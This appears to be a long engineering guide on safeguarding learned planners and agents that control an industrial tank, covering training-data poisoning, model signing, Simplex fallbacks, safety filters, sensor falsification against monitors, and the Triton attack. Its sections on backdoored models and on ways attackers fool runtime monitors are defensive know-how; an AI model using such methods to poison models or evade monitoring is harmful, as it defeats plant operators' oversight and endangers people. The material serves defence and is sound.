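One way to check a tank's training records is to estimate the inflow from the outflow and the change in level, then divide that estimate by the recorded inflow. The result should lie between 0.8 and 1.2. If an attacker has halved every recorded change in level, the estimate falls halfway between the true inflow and the outflow. A good planner keeps those two flows close together, so nearly all the false records pass. A record with an inflow of 1.0 and an outflow of 0.5 would fail, because the estimate would be 0.75, but the tank rarely runs that way.

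The SIS level sensor is a better check because it would show a rise of about 0.38 m over the same interval, while the historian showed 0.19 m. The plant can export the SIS readings over a one-way link, so the comparison does not open a path into the SIS.

The engineer should also count the records in each range of tank levels, because CISA and its partners warn that safety-related edge cases are hard to capture. If only 40 of a year's 35,040 records are above 3.5 m, a model trained on that year's data has learned very little about a nearly full tank, even if every record is genuine.

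### Training, signing and loading

Training should run on computers reserved for it, with no internet access and fixed software versions. A second person should review any change to the score or the simulator, because a single edit can move the tank's target level from 2.5 m to 3.9 m. The training record should include the hash of the dataset, the score, the software versions and the random seed. For a small policy, another engineer can often use this record to repeat the training on a different computer and get an identical file. Large models trained on many processors may not reproduce exactly.

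The model should be signed as soon as it passes its tests, because an attacker can add a backdoor to a finished network. The signing software combines the file's hash with a secret key to produce a signature. The planner's computer holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. The secret key should stay off the training computers, or an intruder there could sign their own model.

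The signature has to cover more than the network's weights. Suppose the planner divides each level by 5 m before passing it to the network. Someone who changes that divisor to 6.25 m can make a level of 4.0 m register as 3.2 m without altering the network's file. For a language-model agent, the signed package should include the prompt, the tool definitions and the plant documents it retrieves.

Every time the planner's computer loads the model, it should verify the signature before opening the file, because some common model formats can run code when opened. If verification fails, the computer should refuse to load the model and alert an operator, and the fallback controller should run the tank.

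### Checking a verified model against physics

A valid signature proves which model is running, not that the model is sound, since a plant may unknowingly sign a poisoned one.

In *BALLAST*, Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues (2026) tested an additional safeguard on a simulated water-treatment plant. Their system keeps changing the network addresses of the plant's devices to hinder intruders, and a learned model, which is not a planner, predicts whether each change would disturb the water treatment. The researchers assumed that an attacker could not tamper with the model's verified weights but could poison up to 10% of the historian records used to retrain it. In 78.5% of trials, the poisoned model approved a change that took the plant outside its safe limits.

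An independent check reduced this to 12.1%. It calculates whether the change in a tank's volume matches the flows in and out. It raises an alert if the model agrees with the level readings but the volumes do not add up, because someone has probably falsified the readings and the model has adapted to them. It also raises an alert if the volumes add up but the model suddenly disagrees with the readings, because the model is probably wrong. The system treats a disagreement that grows over weeks as ordinary wear, so it might miss an attacker who works slowly.

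These percentages are best read as approximate, because the paper reports 100 trials for each type of attack, and 100 trials cannot produce a rate of 12.1%. The experiments also used no industrial hardware, and the check fails if an attacker falsifies the readings and the command logs together. The result still supports placing a simple physical check beside a learned model, such as the tank PLC's comparison of the level with the outflow. How much this would help a planner is unknown, because a planner's errors reach the valve much more directly.

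### Protecting the check itself

An intruder who takes over the controller could turn off such a check. Verifying software at start-up does not prevent this, because an attacker can exploit a memory flaw while it is running. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor whose memory ordinary software cannot read or change.

In *CyFence*, Longari, Pozone and colleagues (2025) used a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, to guard a controller for a car's anti-lock brakes. The controller runs outside the protected area, which receives the sensor readings, stores the controller's settings, checks each output and decides what to do if the check fails. They argue that a small amount of trusted code is easier to verify, particularly when the controller is a learned model, and that updating code inside the protected area would give attackers another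 way in.

On a development board with a modest processor, the check added 502 microseconds to each control cycle with a standard maths library and 27 microseconds with a table of precomputed values. The brakes allow 5,000 microseconds per cycle, so the overhead was about 10% with the library and 0.5% with the table. Longari and colleagues call both negligible, but a busy controller might not have 10% to spare. In simulated braking from 126 km/h, the most severe attack on the controller's setpoint lengthened the braking distance by 27.8 m without the check and by 1.0 m with it.

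On the tank, a PLC with a suitable processor could run the level rule and the handover to the fallback controller in its protected part. The level rule works however the planner reaches its decision. CyFence's own limits would not carry over to a learned planner, because they come from the theory of linear control loops. Neither the level rule nor CyFence's limits would detect a false level reading. Longari and colleagues assume that sensor data is genuine, and CyFence's check also misses tampering that stays within its limits.

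### Retraining as a change to the control system

Many industrial plants review modifications before they go into service, under a procedure called management of change. Someone describes the change, engineers review its hazards, a named manager approves it, and staff update the documents. Retraining belongs under this procedure because a new model, like an edited PLC program, may set a different outflow in the same situation. Retraining is easy to overlook because such procedures usually exempt like-for-like replacements. A retrained model looks like one because it has the same inputs and outputs as the old model, and perhaps the same file name.

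CISA and its partners tell owners to treat AI systems like any other new OT system and to refine models in simulation before deployment. They also suggest putting an AI system's recommendations through the plant's existing change management process. It makes at least as much sense to apply that process to the model and to any new prompt, score or version of the software that runs the model.

After each update, the plant should repeat

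1. the checks on the training set, including a comparison with the previous set;
2. the simulated tests that the planner passed before it first went into service, including the attacks;
3. a comparison of the old and new models on the same inputs;
4. a test that the PLC still accepts good commands and rejects bad ones;
5. a return to the previous version.

To compare the two models, engineers can replay last year's 35,040 decisions through both and examine the largest differences. If the new model outputs 0.7 at a level of 3.4 m where the old one output 1.1, the engineers have to explain why. The replay will not reveal a hidden trigger that never occurred in those records. The plant does not have to repeat the tests of the SIS and the level rule, because neither depends on the model, and this saves a lot of work at every update.

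Some planners can keep learning from the live plant and update themselves after every decision, which helps them adapt to worn pumps and new raw materials. But a test result applies only to the version of the model that engineers tested, and the tank's planner would change 96 times a day. If the repeat tests took eight hours, the planner would change 32 times before they finished. The model would also no longer match its signature. An attacker who falsified the level readings for an afternoon would be training the planner on false data, and the effect could persist after a technician repaired the transmitter.

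Scheduled retraining will often be fast enough. When Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues simulated a model that no longer matched its plant, a 10% error in pump efficiency raised the tracking error by 85% but caused only one violation of the safe limits in 50 runs. They judge retraining necessary when the mismatch exceeds about 15%. Since pumps usually wear gradually, a plant can collect data continuously, train a copy of the model elsewhere and release it after review.

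Limited live adjustment is also reasonable. If the planner updates only its estimate of the inflow, and ordinary code keeps that estimate between 0.8 and 1.2, engineers can test the planner across the whole range in advance.

### Keeping a version to return to

CISA and its partners advise owners to maintain a known good state, so they know when to restore from a backup. For a planner, the backup has to include the previous model, its settings and the software that ran it, because an old model may not load on newer software. Engineers should practise and time the rollback. If it takes more than 20 minutes on the tank, operators should expect the PLC to hand over to the fallback controller.

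An intruder could also reload an old model that the plant withdrew because of a dangerous fault, since its signature is still valid. The loader therefore needs a list of approved versions, normally just the current one and its predecessor.

After a poisoning attack, restoring the previous model may not help, because it may also have been trained on poisoned data. Suppose a plant retrains its model at the start of each month, someone alters the historian's data in mid-March, and nobody notices until late June. The April, May and June models are all suspect, so the plant needs the March one. It can identify and restore that model only if it has kept older versions and a record of which data went into each. The March model should go through the tests again before use, because the plant may have changed since then.

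### What to require from suppliers

Many plants will buy their planner, so the supplier will do much of this work. IEC 62443-4-1 (IEC, 2018) sets requirements for developing industrial products securely. These apply to a product's developer and maintainer but not its user. If a plant's own engineers retrain the model, they are arguably doing a maintainer's job and should follow the same requirements. The main requirements could mean the following for a learned planner.

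| Requirement in IEC 62443-4-1 | What to ask of a model supplier |
|---|---|
| File integrity (SM-6) | Sign the model together with its settings |
| Development environment (SM-7) | Control access to the training computers, data and score |
| Private keys (SM-8) | Keep signing keys away from the training computers |
| External components (SM-9) | Check base models, datasets and libraries from other parties |
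| Security-related issues (DM-1 to DM-6) | Investigate and disclose harmful commands as well as software bugs |
| Security updates (SUM-1 to SUM-5) | Test, document and deliver each retrained model as an update |

CENELEC (2026), the European committee for electrotechnical standards, has drafted an amendment that would add a section on risk management and align the European version of the standard with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The draft was still out for comment this spring, so a contract should refer to the 2018 edition for now.

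Two other parts of the series cover work at the plant. LDRA's *IEC 62443* lists IEC 62443-2-3 as covering patch management and IEC 62443-2-4 as covering installation and maintenance, so IEC 62443-2-4 is the part for service providers. A plant can handle a retrained model under its patching procedure by keeping an inventory of versions, testing the model and planning an installation date. A vendor that logs in to retrain or tune the planner is acting as a service provider and should have to meet the plant's rules on access and record-keeping, even if it also developed the product.

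The contract should require a bill of materials, which is a list of a product's software components. In their December guidance, CISA and its partners treated the minimum contents as the same for AI and other software. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has since published additional minimum elements for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, these include the identity and provenance of the datasets used throughout a model's life. For the tank's planner, the list would name the model version, the historian records, the simulator and any base model from another company. If that company later found a backdoor in its model, the plant could quickly tell whether it was affected.

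The G7 elements are voluntary, but they may become a reference point for vendor contracts, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). They are also likely to change, according to *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) from ANSSI, France's national cyber-security agency. The contract should therefore specify the fields it requires. A bill of materials is only the vendor's declaration, so the plant also needs a way to verify it. NIST's secure development framework, in Chainguard's *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Table, NIST SP 800-218*, suggests requiring suppliers to provide provenance data and a way to check the integrity of components.

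CISA and its partners also want vendors to tell customers about any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The contract needs a deadline for this, perhaps 24 hours, and should define a reportable fault by its effect. On the tank, it could be any command that the level rule had to override. The vendor should also have to report faults at other customers' plants, because the same model may be running there.

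If the contract promises that the planner can run without a connection to the vendor, the plant should test this during commissioning by disconnecting it for a day. The test may reveal that the planner depends on an undisclosed licence check or hosted component. The vendor should not have the right to replace the model without the plant's approval.

The operator should control the switch that disables AI features, and the switch should work without the vendor's servers. It also has to hand control of the tank to the fallback controller or a person. If it only stopped the planner, the PLC would keep the last outflow until its 20-minute timeout.

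When the plant retires the planner, it should delete the planner's account, close its network connections and remove every version from the approved list. It should archive the models and training records in case someone later has to investigate an incident. The vendor's copies are harder to erase, because deleting the data does not remove what a model has retained from it. The contract should therefore state from the start whether the vendor may train on the plant's data, and require it to delete any models that contain it.

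## Adding a fallback controller and an independent shutdown system

If the planner stops sending output or its model file fails the signature check, the PLC transfers control of the tank to a fallback controller. The plant also needs this transfer when the planner is running normally with a validly signed model file but is pushing the tank towards a trip. An engineer has to decide how the fallback controller works, when it takes over, and what protects the tank if it takes over too late.

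### The Simplex architecture

Most designs of this kind follow the Simplex architecture. Engineers first used it to test new controllers and to upgrade controllers on running systems, as Nesti, Salamini and colleagues recount in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as an architecture for process control, so it suits a tank well. In every cycle, three components do the following:

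1. The planner proposes a command. Nobody has to prove anything about how it chose.
2. The fallback controller works out its own command. It is simple enough for engineers to verify in advance.
3. The switching monitor asks whether the fallback could still keep the plant safe if the planner stayed in charge until the next check. If so, it passes on the planner's command. If not, it passes on the fallback's.

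A fallback for the tank fits on one line:

outflow = 1.0 + (level − 2.5), kept between 0.5 and 1.5

When the level is at or above 3.0 m, the fallback sets the outflow to its maximum of 1.5 cubic metres a minute. The inflow never exceeds 1.2 cubic metres a minute, so the level must fall. An engineer can check by hand that the tank settles at 2.7 m with the highest inflow and at 2.3 m with the lowest. The fallback passes every swing in the inflow on to the next unit, which is one reason to prefer a planner.

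The monitor's check in step 3 is the hard part. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) separates admissible states, which break no limit, from recoverable ones, in which the fallback can keep the plant safe indefinitely. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a survey of these methods, illustrates the difference with a car heading for a wall. If the car can brake at 1 metre per second squared, it can stop from 10 metres per second within 50 metres. At 11 metres per second and the same distance, its state is still admissible but no longer recoverable, because it cannot stop before the wall.

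The delay in the tank's valve acts like momentum. If the outflow takes two minutes to respond to a new command, a tank at 4.49 m that is rising at 0.035 m a minute will trip even if the fallback takes over at once. The fallback also needs enough outflow capacity. If debris in the outlet limited the flow to 1.1, the fallback could not recover from any level while 1.2 was coming in.

Simplex protects the plant from the planner but from few other sources of failure. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex's guarantee holds only if the monitor and the fallback controller run correctly in every control cycle, so a crash of the operating system they run on removes it. The monitor and fallback should therefore not share a server with the planner. For the tank, both should run in the PLC.

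Nesti and colleagues show one way to isolate a learned controller when everything has to share one computer. They used a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that splits a processor into isolated parts. The learned controller ran under Linux in one part, while the sensing, the valve or motor commands, the monitor and the fallback ran in the other. They tested this on an inverted pendulum and a small rover, and report that the fallback prevented faults caused by the learned component. An intruder who took over the Linux side could not easily reach the monitor, but false sensor readings would still cause the monitor to make errors.

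### Deriving the switching level

A common way to set the switching point, according to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, is to start from the edge of the recoverable region and subtract the furthest the plant could move in one time step. The tank also needs an allowance for the valve delay and for ordinary error in the level transmitter, say 0.05 m:

switching level = trip level − sensor error − fastest rise × (checking interval + valve delay)

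The fastest rise that the planner's permitted commands can cause is 0.035 m a minute. If the monitor checks only when the planner makes a decision, every 15 minutes, the limit is

4.5 − 0.05 − 0.035 × (15 + 2) = 3.855 m.

If it checks every minute, the limit is

4.5 − 0.05 − 0.035 × (1 + 2) = 4.345 m.

The worst case uses all of the large margin in the first figure. Suppose the transmitter shows 3.854 m when the true level is 3.904 m, and the planner orders 0.5 just as the inflow reaches 1.2. The true level is then 4.429 m at the next check and 4.499 m by the time the valve has opened.

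More frequent checks therefore give the planner almost half a metre of extra room. They add almost no computing load, since a PLC runs its program many times a second. The PLC's level rule lets the planner work up to 4.0 m, so a limit of 3.855 m would interrupt a planner that was still within that rule. With a limit of 4.345 m, operators would know that a handover meant something else had gone wrong. The same arithmetic gives limits of 1.145 m and 0.655 m above the lower trip.

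All these figures assume that the outflow never drops below 0.5. An intruder who got past the command filter could close the outlet completely, and the level would then rise at 0.06 m a minute. With a limit of 4.345 m, the tank could reach 4.575 m, which is above the trip level. Lowering the limit by only 7.5 cm, to 4.27 m, would cover this case and seems worthwhile. The lower limit works only if the monitor sits between the valve and everyone who can write to the valve remotely. Otherwise the intruder can overwrite the fallback controller's command too.

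A monitor can also base its decision on the proposed command instead of the worst possible one. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025), a delivery robot's monitor predicts the next state from the learned controller's command and switches to the fallback only if that state would be unsafe. On the tank, an outflow of 1.1 at a reading of 4.0 m can raise the level by at most 0.085 m in 17 minutes, so even a monitor that checks every 15 minutes could allow that command. The prediction is useful in normal operation, but it depends on the valve carrying out the planner's command.

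### Handing control back

The 2025 robot design waits a minimum time before returning control to the learned controller, because switching rapidly between two controllers can make a system unstable even when each is stable alone. Without this wait, a planner that kept commanding 0.5 would raise the tank level to the limit, and the fallback controller would take over. The planner would regain control as soon as the level dipped and raise it again, making the valve swing back and forth every few minutes.

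The survey of run time assurance calls a monitor "latched" if it keeps the fallback in control until some separate condition is met, such as approval by a person. Latching suits a planner that may be under attack, because the cause of the handover could still be present. At the highest inflow, the fallback takes about 97 minutes to lower the tank level from just below the trip point to 3.0 m. An operator can use that time to find out why the handover happened before deciding whether to return control to the planner.

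False alarms can lead people to switch off a safety system. The survey draws many of its examples from a system that stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. The system's designers ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions, and one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. Operators may also switch off a fallback that interrupts good production every week, which is another reason to check every minute.

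### Safety filters

Simplex discards the planner's command altogether. A safety filter changes it as little as possible. Engineers usually build the filter on a control barrier function, written h, which measures how much safety margin remains. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter accepts a command u in state x if

∇h(x)ᵀ (f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −α h(x).

The term f describes what the plant does by itself, B describes the effect of the command, and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The left side is the rate at which the margin changes. The inequality lets the margin shrink only in proportion to what is left, so it cannot shrink at all at the edge of the safe region. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) sets out the standard filter, which picks the permitted command closest to the planner's that satisfies the inequality. A plant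 that starts in the safe region stays there, provided the equations are right.

For the tank, the margin can be h = 4.0 − level. With the inflow at its worst, the inequality becomes

(outflow − 1.2) ÷ 20 ≥ −α (4.0 − level).

If α is 1/15 per minute, rearranging this gives the level rule already in the PLC, so that rule is a small safety filter. When the planner outputs an outflow of 0.6 at a level of 3.7 m, the filter raises the outflow to 0.8 without taking control away from the planner.

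*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a version for plants that act in steps. A setting between 0 and 1 limits the share of the remaining margin that one step may use. The level rule corresponds to a setting of 1. At 0.5, the filter would start raising the planner's lowest commands at 2.95 m instead of about 3.48 m, and at 3.7 m it would require an outflow of 1.0. It would correct the planner more gently but much more often.

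A safety filter requires more knowledge of the plant than Simplex does. Someone has to write the equations and find a suitable h, which is generally difficult to do by analysis, according to the same paper. There may also be no acceptable command, because the safety condition can conflict with the limits of the equipment. Suppose the tank's valve could change the flow by only 0.1 every 15 minutes. At 3.9 m with the outflow at 0.5, the inequality requires an outflow of about 1.07, but the valve can raise it only to 0.6. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, give tests that show in advance where a linear plant is free of such conflicts. Their examples include an aircraft but no process plant.

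### Shielding

A shield can detect the problem with the slow valve in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute one before training from a list of safety rules and a coarse model of everything the plant might do. The rules are written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time such as "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds". A program then treats safety as a game between the controller and the plant, and finds every state from which the controller can always avoid breaking a rule. The shield either offers the planner only the actions that stay within those states or replaces a forbidden action after the planner has chosen it.

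Their example is a 100-litre water tank that fills at up to 2 litres a second while the inlet valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new position for at least three seconds. Once opened, it can let in up to 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. Even this small problem produced a game with 602 states.

The example tank with the slow valve shows why looking ahead matters. Suppose the level is a normal 2.5 m, the outflow is 0.6, and the planner commands 0.5. The level rule allows this because the tank can only reach about 3.03 m in the next 15 minutes. But the valve would then need seven more cycles to return to 1.2, and at the highest inflow the tank would reach 4.6 m. A shield would block the command. If the outflow stayed at 0.6 for that cycle, the peak would be about 4.08 m.

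A shield has to stay in place after training, because the finished policy may still choose unsafe actions and rely on the shield to correct them. The shield's guarantee also holds only while the plant behaves as the coarse model assumes. For example, the proof would no longer apply if 3 litres a second flowed into Alshiekh and colleagues' tank.

| Method | What engineers must know about the plant | What happens to a bad command | Where it struggles |
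|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The states from which the fallback recovers, and how fast the plant can leave them | The fallback takes over | A cautious estimate makes it switch early |
| Safety filter | Equations for the plant, and a margin function h | The filter adjusts it slightly | Slow or weak equipment may leave no solution |
| Shield | Written safety rules, and a coarse model that leaves nothing out | The shield substitutes a safe one or never offers the bad one | Building that model for a complex plant |

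Simplex looks like the best starting point for most plants because they already have a conventional controller to serve as the fallback, and engineers usually know a good deal about where it works. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) also prefer Simplex when computing power is limited. They note that safety filters can make equipment chatter near a boundary, and that the optimisation may not finish in time in plants with complicated equations. On their robot, the switching decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. A simple plant like the tank can use both, with the level rule correcting individual commands and the Simplex monitor as a backup.

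### When the level reading is false

All three methods depend on accurate measurements. On the tank, the planner, the level rule, the monitor and the horn share one level transmitter. If a fault or an attack makes it read 0.8 m low, the monitor that checks every minute will act at a reading of 4.345 m, which corresponds to a true level of 5.145 m. The rim is at 5.0 m, so the tank will overflow before the monitor acts.

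The more cautious monitor does little better, because its limit of 3.855 m now corresponds to a true level of 4.655 m, and in the worst case the tank overflows before the next check. If the reading were no more than 0.55 m low, either monitor would still prevent an overflow, though not a trip. The horn sounds at a true level of 4.8 m, which at worst-case flows is less than six minutes before the tank overflows.

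The survey of run time assurance recommends checking that the monitor's inputs are arriving and are within a reasonable range. A reading of 4.2 m passes both checks. Comparing the level reading with the flows can expose some false readings, but the shutdown system should not depend on that comparison catching them. If the SIS shared the transmitter, it would trip at a true level of 5.3 m, which the tank can never reach. With its own transmitter, it trips at 4.5 m, while the other one still shows 3.7 m.

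### How many sensors an attacker may corrupt

The plant could instead install several transmitters and compare their readings. Control theorists call this secure state estimation, and *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) gives the general condition for it. If an attacker can corrupt any q sensors, the true state can be recovered with certainty only if the remaining readings would still determine it after any 2q sensors were removed.

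The factor of two is needed because the attacker must always control fewer than half of the transmitters. If one transmitter shows 3.7 m and another shows 4.5 m, and either might be false, nobody can tell which one is. With a third transmitter, the two that agree outvote the one that doesn't. For level transmitters alone, the condition therefore requires 2q + 1 of them to withstand q false readings, which means three for one false reading and five for two.

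Detecting a false reading takes fewer sensors than correcting it. According to *On Redundant Observability* (2018), a system that can correct q corrupted sensors can detect twice as many. Two transmitters are enough to show that one of them is wrong. That may be enough for a shutdown system, which can trip whenever either transmitter shows a high level. An attacker who controls one of the two can then cause a needless trip but cannot prevent a necessary one. With three transmitters and a rule that two must agree, an attacker who controls one can do neither.

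Other instruments count if their readings depend on the level. A pressure gauge at the base of the tank counts because the pressure there increases with the depth of the liquid. A flow meter doesn't count because it shows how fast the level is changing, not the level itself.

Fawzi and colleagues assumed a linear plant, no measurement noise and a fixed set of corrupted sensors, but they put no limit on the size of the false values. Checking the condition on a big plant also takes a lot of computation, because the straightforward method can require a separate calculation for every possible subset of sensors, or about a billion calculations for 30 sensors.

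The assessor should also set q to the number of sensors that one intrusion could reach, which may be more than the number likely to fail by chance. If a single workstation configures all three transmitters, someone who controls it can corrupt all three, and the voting gives no protection.

### Applying the condition to switching monitors

In the single-author preprint *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) points out that the usual Simplex guarantee assumes that the monitor receives the true state, or at worst the true state with random error. The study models mobile radio networks in which a learned policy shifts load between cells. Its theorems concern linear systems in general, so they plausibly carry over to a tank, but its numerical results come from simulated radio networks.

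The first theorem concerns monitors that do not intervene until the plant has actually left its normal region. Such a monitor can guarantee safety against q corrupted measurements only if the plant meets the 2q condition. The condition is necessary with or without measurement noise, but it is sufficient for the full guarantee only when there is no noise.

The second theorem relaxes this requirement, so that a monitor needs only the part of the plant's state that determines whether the plant is safe. To detect an overflow, for example, it needs the liquid's level but not its temperature, so a false thermometer reading need not make it fail. In a simulated ring of six cells, the monitor could tolerate one false channel when it needed the whole state, two when safety depended on a single cell, and three when safety depended on the total load. Across 32 simulated networks, a safety condition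 based on total load raised the tolerable number in 78% of cases, but never in networks arranged as a chain.

The finding about trusted sensors is probably the most useful one for a plant. Some measurements in the simulated network came from counters inside the base station, which a handset could not falsify. With two such counters, the monitor could tolerate one false channel among the rest. With three, it could tolerate false values on all six handset channels at once, because three counters were enough to determine the state by themselves. On the tank, one level transmitter that the attacker cannot reach is enough to determine the level, so it does more for safety than a fourth or fifth transmitter on the same network as the others.

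Al-Eryani also found that a small error in a model fitted to data could raise the apparent tolerance from one channel to three. A plant that fits its own model should not rely on a calculated tolerance without allowing for noise and model error.

If there are too few trusted sensors, the monitor can still protect the plant by switching to the fallback whenever any state that fits the readings is dangerous. When two transmitters disagree, it acts on the higher reading. Without noise, such a monitor never misses a real danger, but it gives an attacker an easy way to force the fallback and disrupt production. Many owners might prefer an occasional overflow to weekly interruptions if the tank holds water, but not if it holds acid.

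The argument also applies to monitors that judge software agents by whether their messages agree. Al-Eryani tested one with five agents. The monitor caught an agent that was simply wrong, cutting its trust score from 1.00 to 0.02. But when all five agents reasoned correctly from false measurements, no score fell below 0.48, even as the network left its safe region. A second language model that reviews a plant's planner will probably have the same weakness if both models read the same historian.

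The fallback can also fail to protect the plant when the readings are accurate. In one experiment, the simulated attacker added real load and falsified nothing. The monitor switched to the fallback correctly, but above a certain load the fallback lacked the capacity to cope. In the tank example, if an upstream unit sent in 1.7 cubic metres a minute, the fallback could release only 1.5, and the level would rise slowly until something closed the inlet.

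### An independent shutdown system

The SIS is responsible for closing the inlet. When its own transmitter reads 4.5 m, its own logic shuts a valve on the inlet pipe that the PLC cannot open. At worst-case flows, the valve must close within about 14 minutes of that reading to prevent an overflow, or within 8 minutes if someone has closed the outlet.

Two standards govern such systems. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems of all kinds, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants such as refineries, from the first hazard study to the removal of the equipment. Both grade each safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL), which limits how often it may fail when the plant needs it:

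- SIL 1 allows a failure on between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 demands.
- SIL 2 allows between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000.
- SIL 3 allows between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.
- SIL 4 is ten times stricter again and rare in process plants.

Suppose the tank's SIS fails on 1 demand in 200, which is within SIL 2. If the level reaches 4.5 m once in ten years, the tank overflows about once in 2,000 years. If a badly behaved planner raises the level to 4.5 m once a year, the tank overflows about once in 200 years with the same SIS. The owner should therefore review the required SIL when adding a planner.

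IEC 61511 calls for enough separation between the SIS and the ordinary control system that a failure in the control system cannot impair the SIS. It also advises against sharing a device between the two if its failure would both create a hazard and disable the protection against it, unless an analysis shows that the risk is acceptable. For example, if a shared level transmitter reads too low, the planner keeps filling the tank and the SIS does not detect the overfill.

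A transmitter shared by the switching monitor and the SIS can make both miss the same dangerous rise. If the monitor misses 1 dangerous rise in 10, the SIS misses 1 in 200, and their failures are independent, both will miss 1 in 2,000. If 1 dangerous rise in 100 is caused by a false reading from a transmitter they share, both will miss at least 1 in 100. Even without a shared transmitter, the monitor and the fallback cannot replace the SIS, because they are part of the control system. IEC 61511 allows an owner to claim no more than a tenfold risk reduction for a protective function in the control system unless the function meets the standard's requirements for an SIS.

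The SIL figures cover faults and mistakes but do not account for an intruder changing the program. A SIL 3 system may fail on the next demand if an attacker has altered its logic. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 therefore also requires a security risk assessment of the SIS.

### Triton

In 2017, attackers compromised the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They reached the workstation that engineers used to program the Triconex controllers, made by Schneider Electric, and loaded malware now known as Triton, which could read and change a controller's memory while it was running. The controllers' redundant processors found a mismatch and shut the plant down, and the investigation that followed uncovered the malware. Each controller had a physical key switch that could block program changes, but it had been left in the position that allowed them.

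Nobody was hurt, and the attackers' final aim is not publicly known. With control of the safety logic, they could have disabled the protection and then created a dangerous condition through the ordinary control system. Triton is a single case, but it shows that a separate processor and sensors are not enough if the computer that programs the SIS is on a network the attacker can reach.

The example tank has this weakness because the vendor's remote connection reaches a workstation that programs both the PLC and the SIS. The plant should give the SIS its own workstation, with no remote access, and connect it only while someone is making an approved change. The SIS controller's key switch should stay in the run position, and an alarm should sound if anyone turns it. The SIS can still send readings to the planner and the operators over a one-way link. To cause an overflow, an attacker would then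 have to defeat two separate systems, and getting into the SIS would probably require someone on site.

### Protection without a data connection

The last barriers should work even if an intruder controls every computer in the plant. On a pressure vessel, the last barrier is usually a relief valve, which a spring holds shut until the pressure inside overcomes it. The valve runs no software, so an intruder can't disable it through a computer. On the tank, an overflow pipe at 4.8 m carries excess liquid to a basin. If the basin holds 110 cubic metres and the outlet is closed, the basin takes about 92 minutes to fill at the highest inflow, which is enough time for someone to walk to the inlet and close it by hand.

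A mechanical stop can also slow an attack. If the stop prevents the outlet valve from closing below 0.5, an intruder who controls the PLC needs 57 minutes instead of 33 to bring the tank from its normal level to the trip. But the stop also keeps the outlet draining if the inflow fails completely. The tank then reaches the lower trip in 80 minutes, so the SIS needs a separate shut-off valve on the outlet.

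Mechanical devices fail too. Relief valves stick or corrode, overflow pipes clog, and a maintenance crew may forget to reopen an isolating valve, so plants have to inspect these devices on a schedule. A relief valve that opens often is also a problem, because some releases are hazardous.

Engineers also size these devices for particular accidents, and a planner can make new accidents possible. An overflow pipe designed for 1.2 cubic metres a minute is too small if a planner on the upstream unit learns to send 1.7. The owner should recheck the sizing whenever a planner gains a new command or a wider range. Some kinds of damage have no mechanical barrier. A spring can respond to pressure and a float to level, but neither can detect that a planner has ordered the wrong mixture, so protection against that depends on the SIS and its sensors.

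## Testing and proving properties of the planner before use

The level rule, the fallback controller and the SIS limit what a bad planner can do, but the owner still has to decide whether a planner is good enough to connect. Five methods can supply evidence. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they are tests of chosen scenarios, automatic searches for failures, attacks by a red team, statistical bounds from long runs, and formal proof. The strongest methods work only on fairly small problems, so most plants will need several of the five.

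All five need a written definition of failure. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that measuring a model's accuracy or the variety of its test inputs provides limited evidence about whether the whole system is safe. Failure for the tank should therefore be defined as a physical event, such as the level reaching a trip point at 0.5 or 4.5 m.

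A planner small enough to check by hand helps to compare the methods. This one is a neural network with two internal units, where x is the level in metres:

h1 = max(0, x − 2)

h2 = max(0, x − 2.5)

outflow = 1 + 0.4 h1 − 0.4 h2

The function max(0, …), known as a ReLU, is a common building block of neural networks. Below 2.0 m, this planner orders an outflow of 1.0 cubic metres a minute. The order rises steadily to 1.2 at 2.5 m and stays there. The planner has a serious fault, even though 1.2 matches the highest inflow and a tank above 2.5 m therefore cannot get any fuller.

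### Scenario tests and searches for failures

In a scenario test, engineers write a list of situations, run each in a simulator and compare the result with what they expected. For the tank, the inflow might jump from 0.8 to 1.2, the level transmitter might freeze, or the planner might restart halfway through an interval. These tests take little effort to run and are easy to repeat after every retraining, but passing them shows only that the planner can handle the situations on the list.

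Random scenarios can miss failures that a constant inflow would cause. Suppose a simulator starts the tank at 2.6 m and picks a new inflow at random between 0.8 and 1.2 every 15 minutes for four hours. The chance that the small planner trips the tank in a run is less than one in ten million. But if the inflow stays at 0.8, the planner keeps releasing at least 1.0, and the tank drains to the lower trip level in about 184 minutes.

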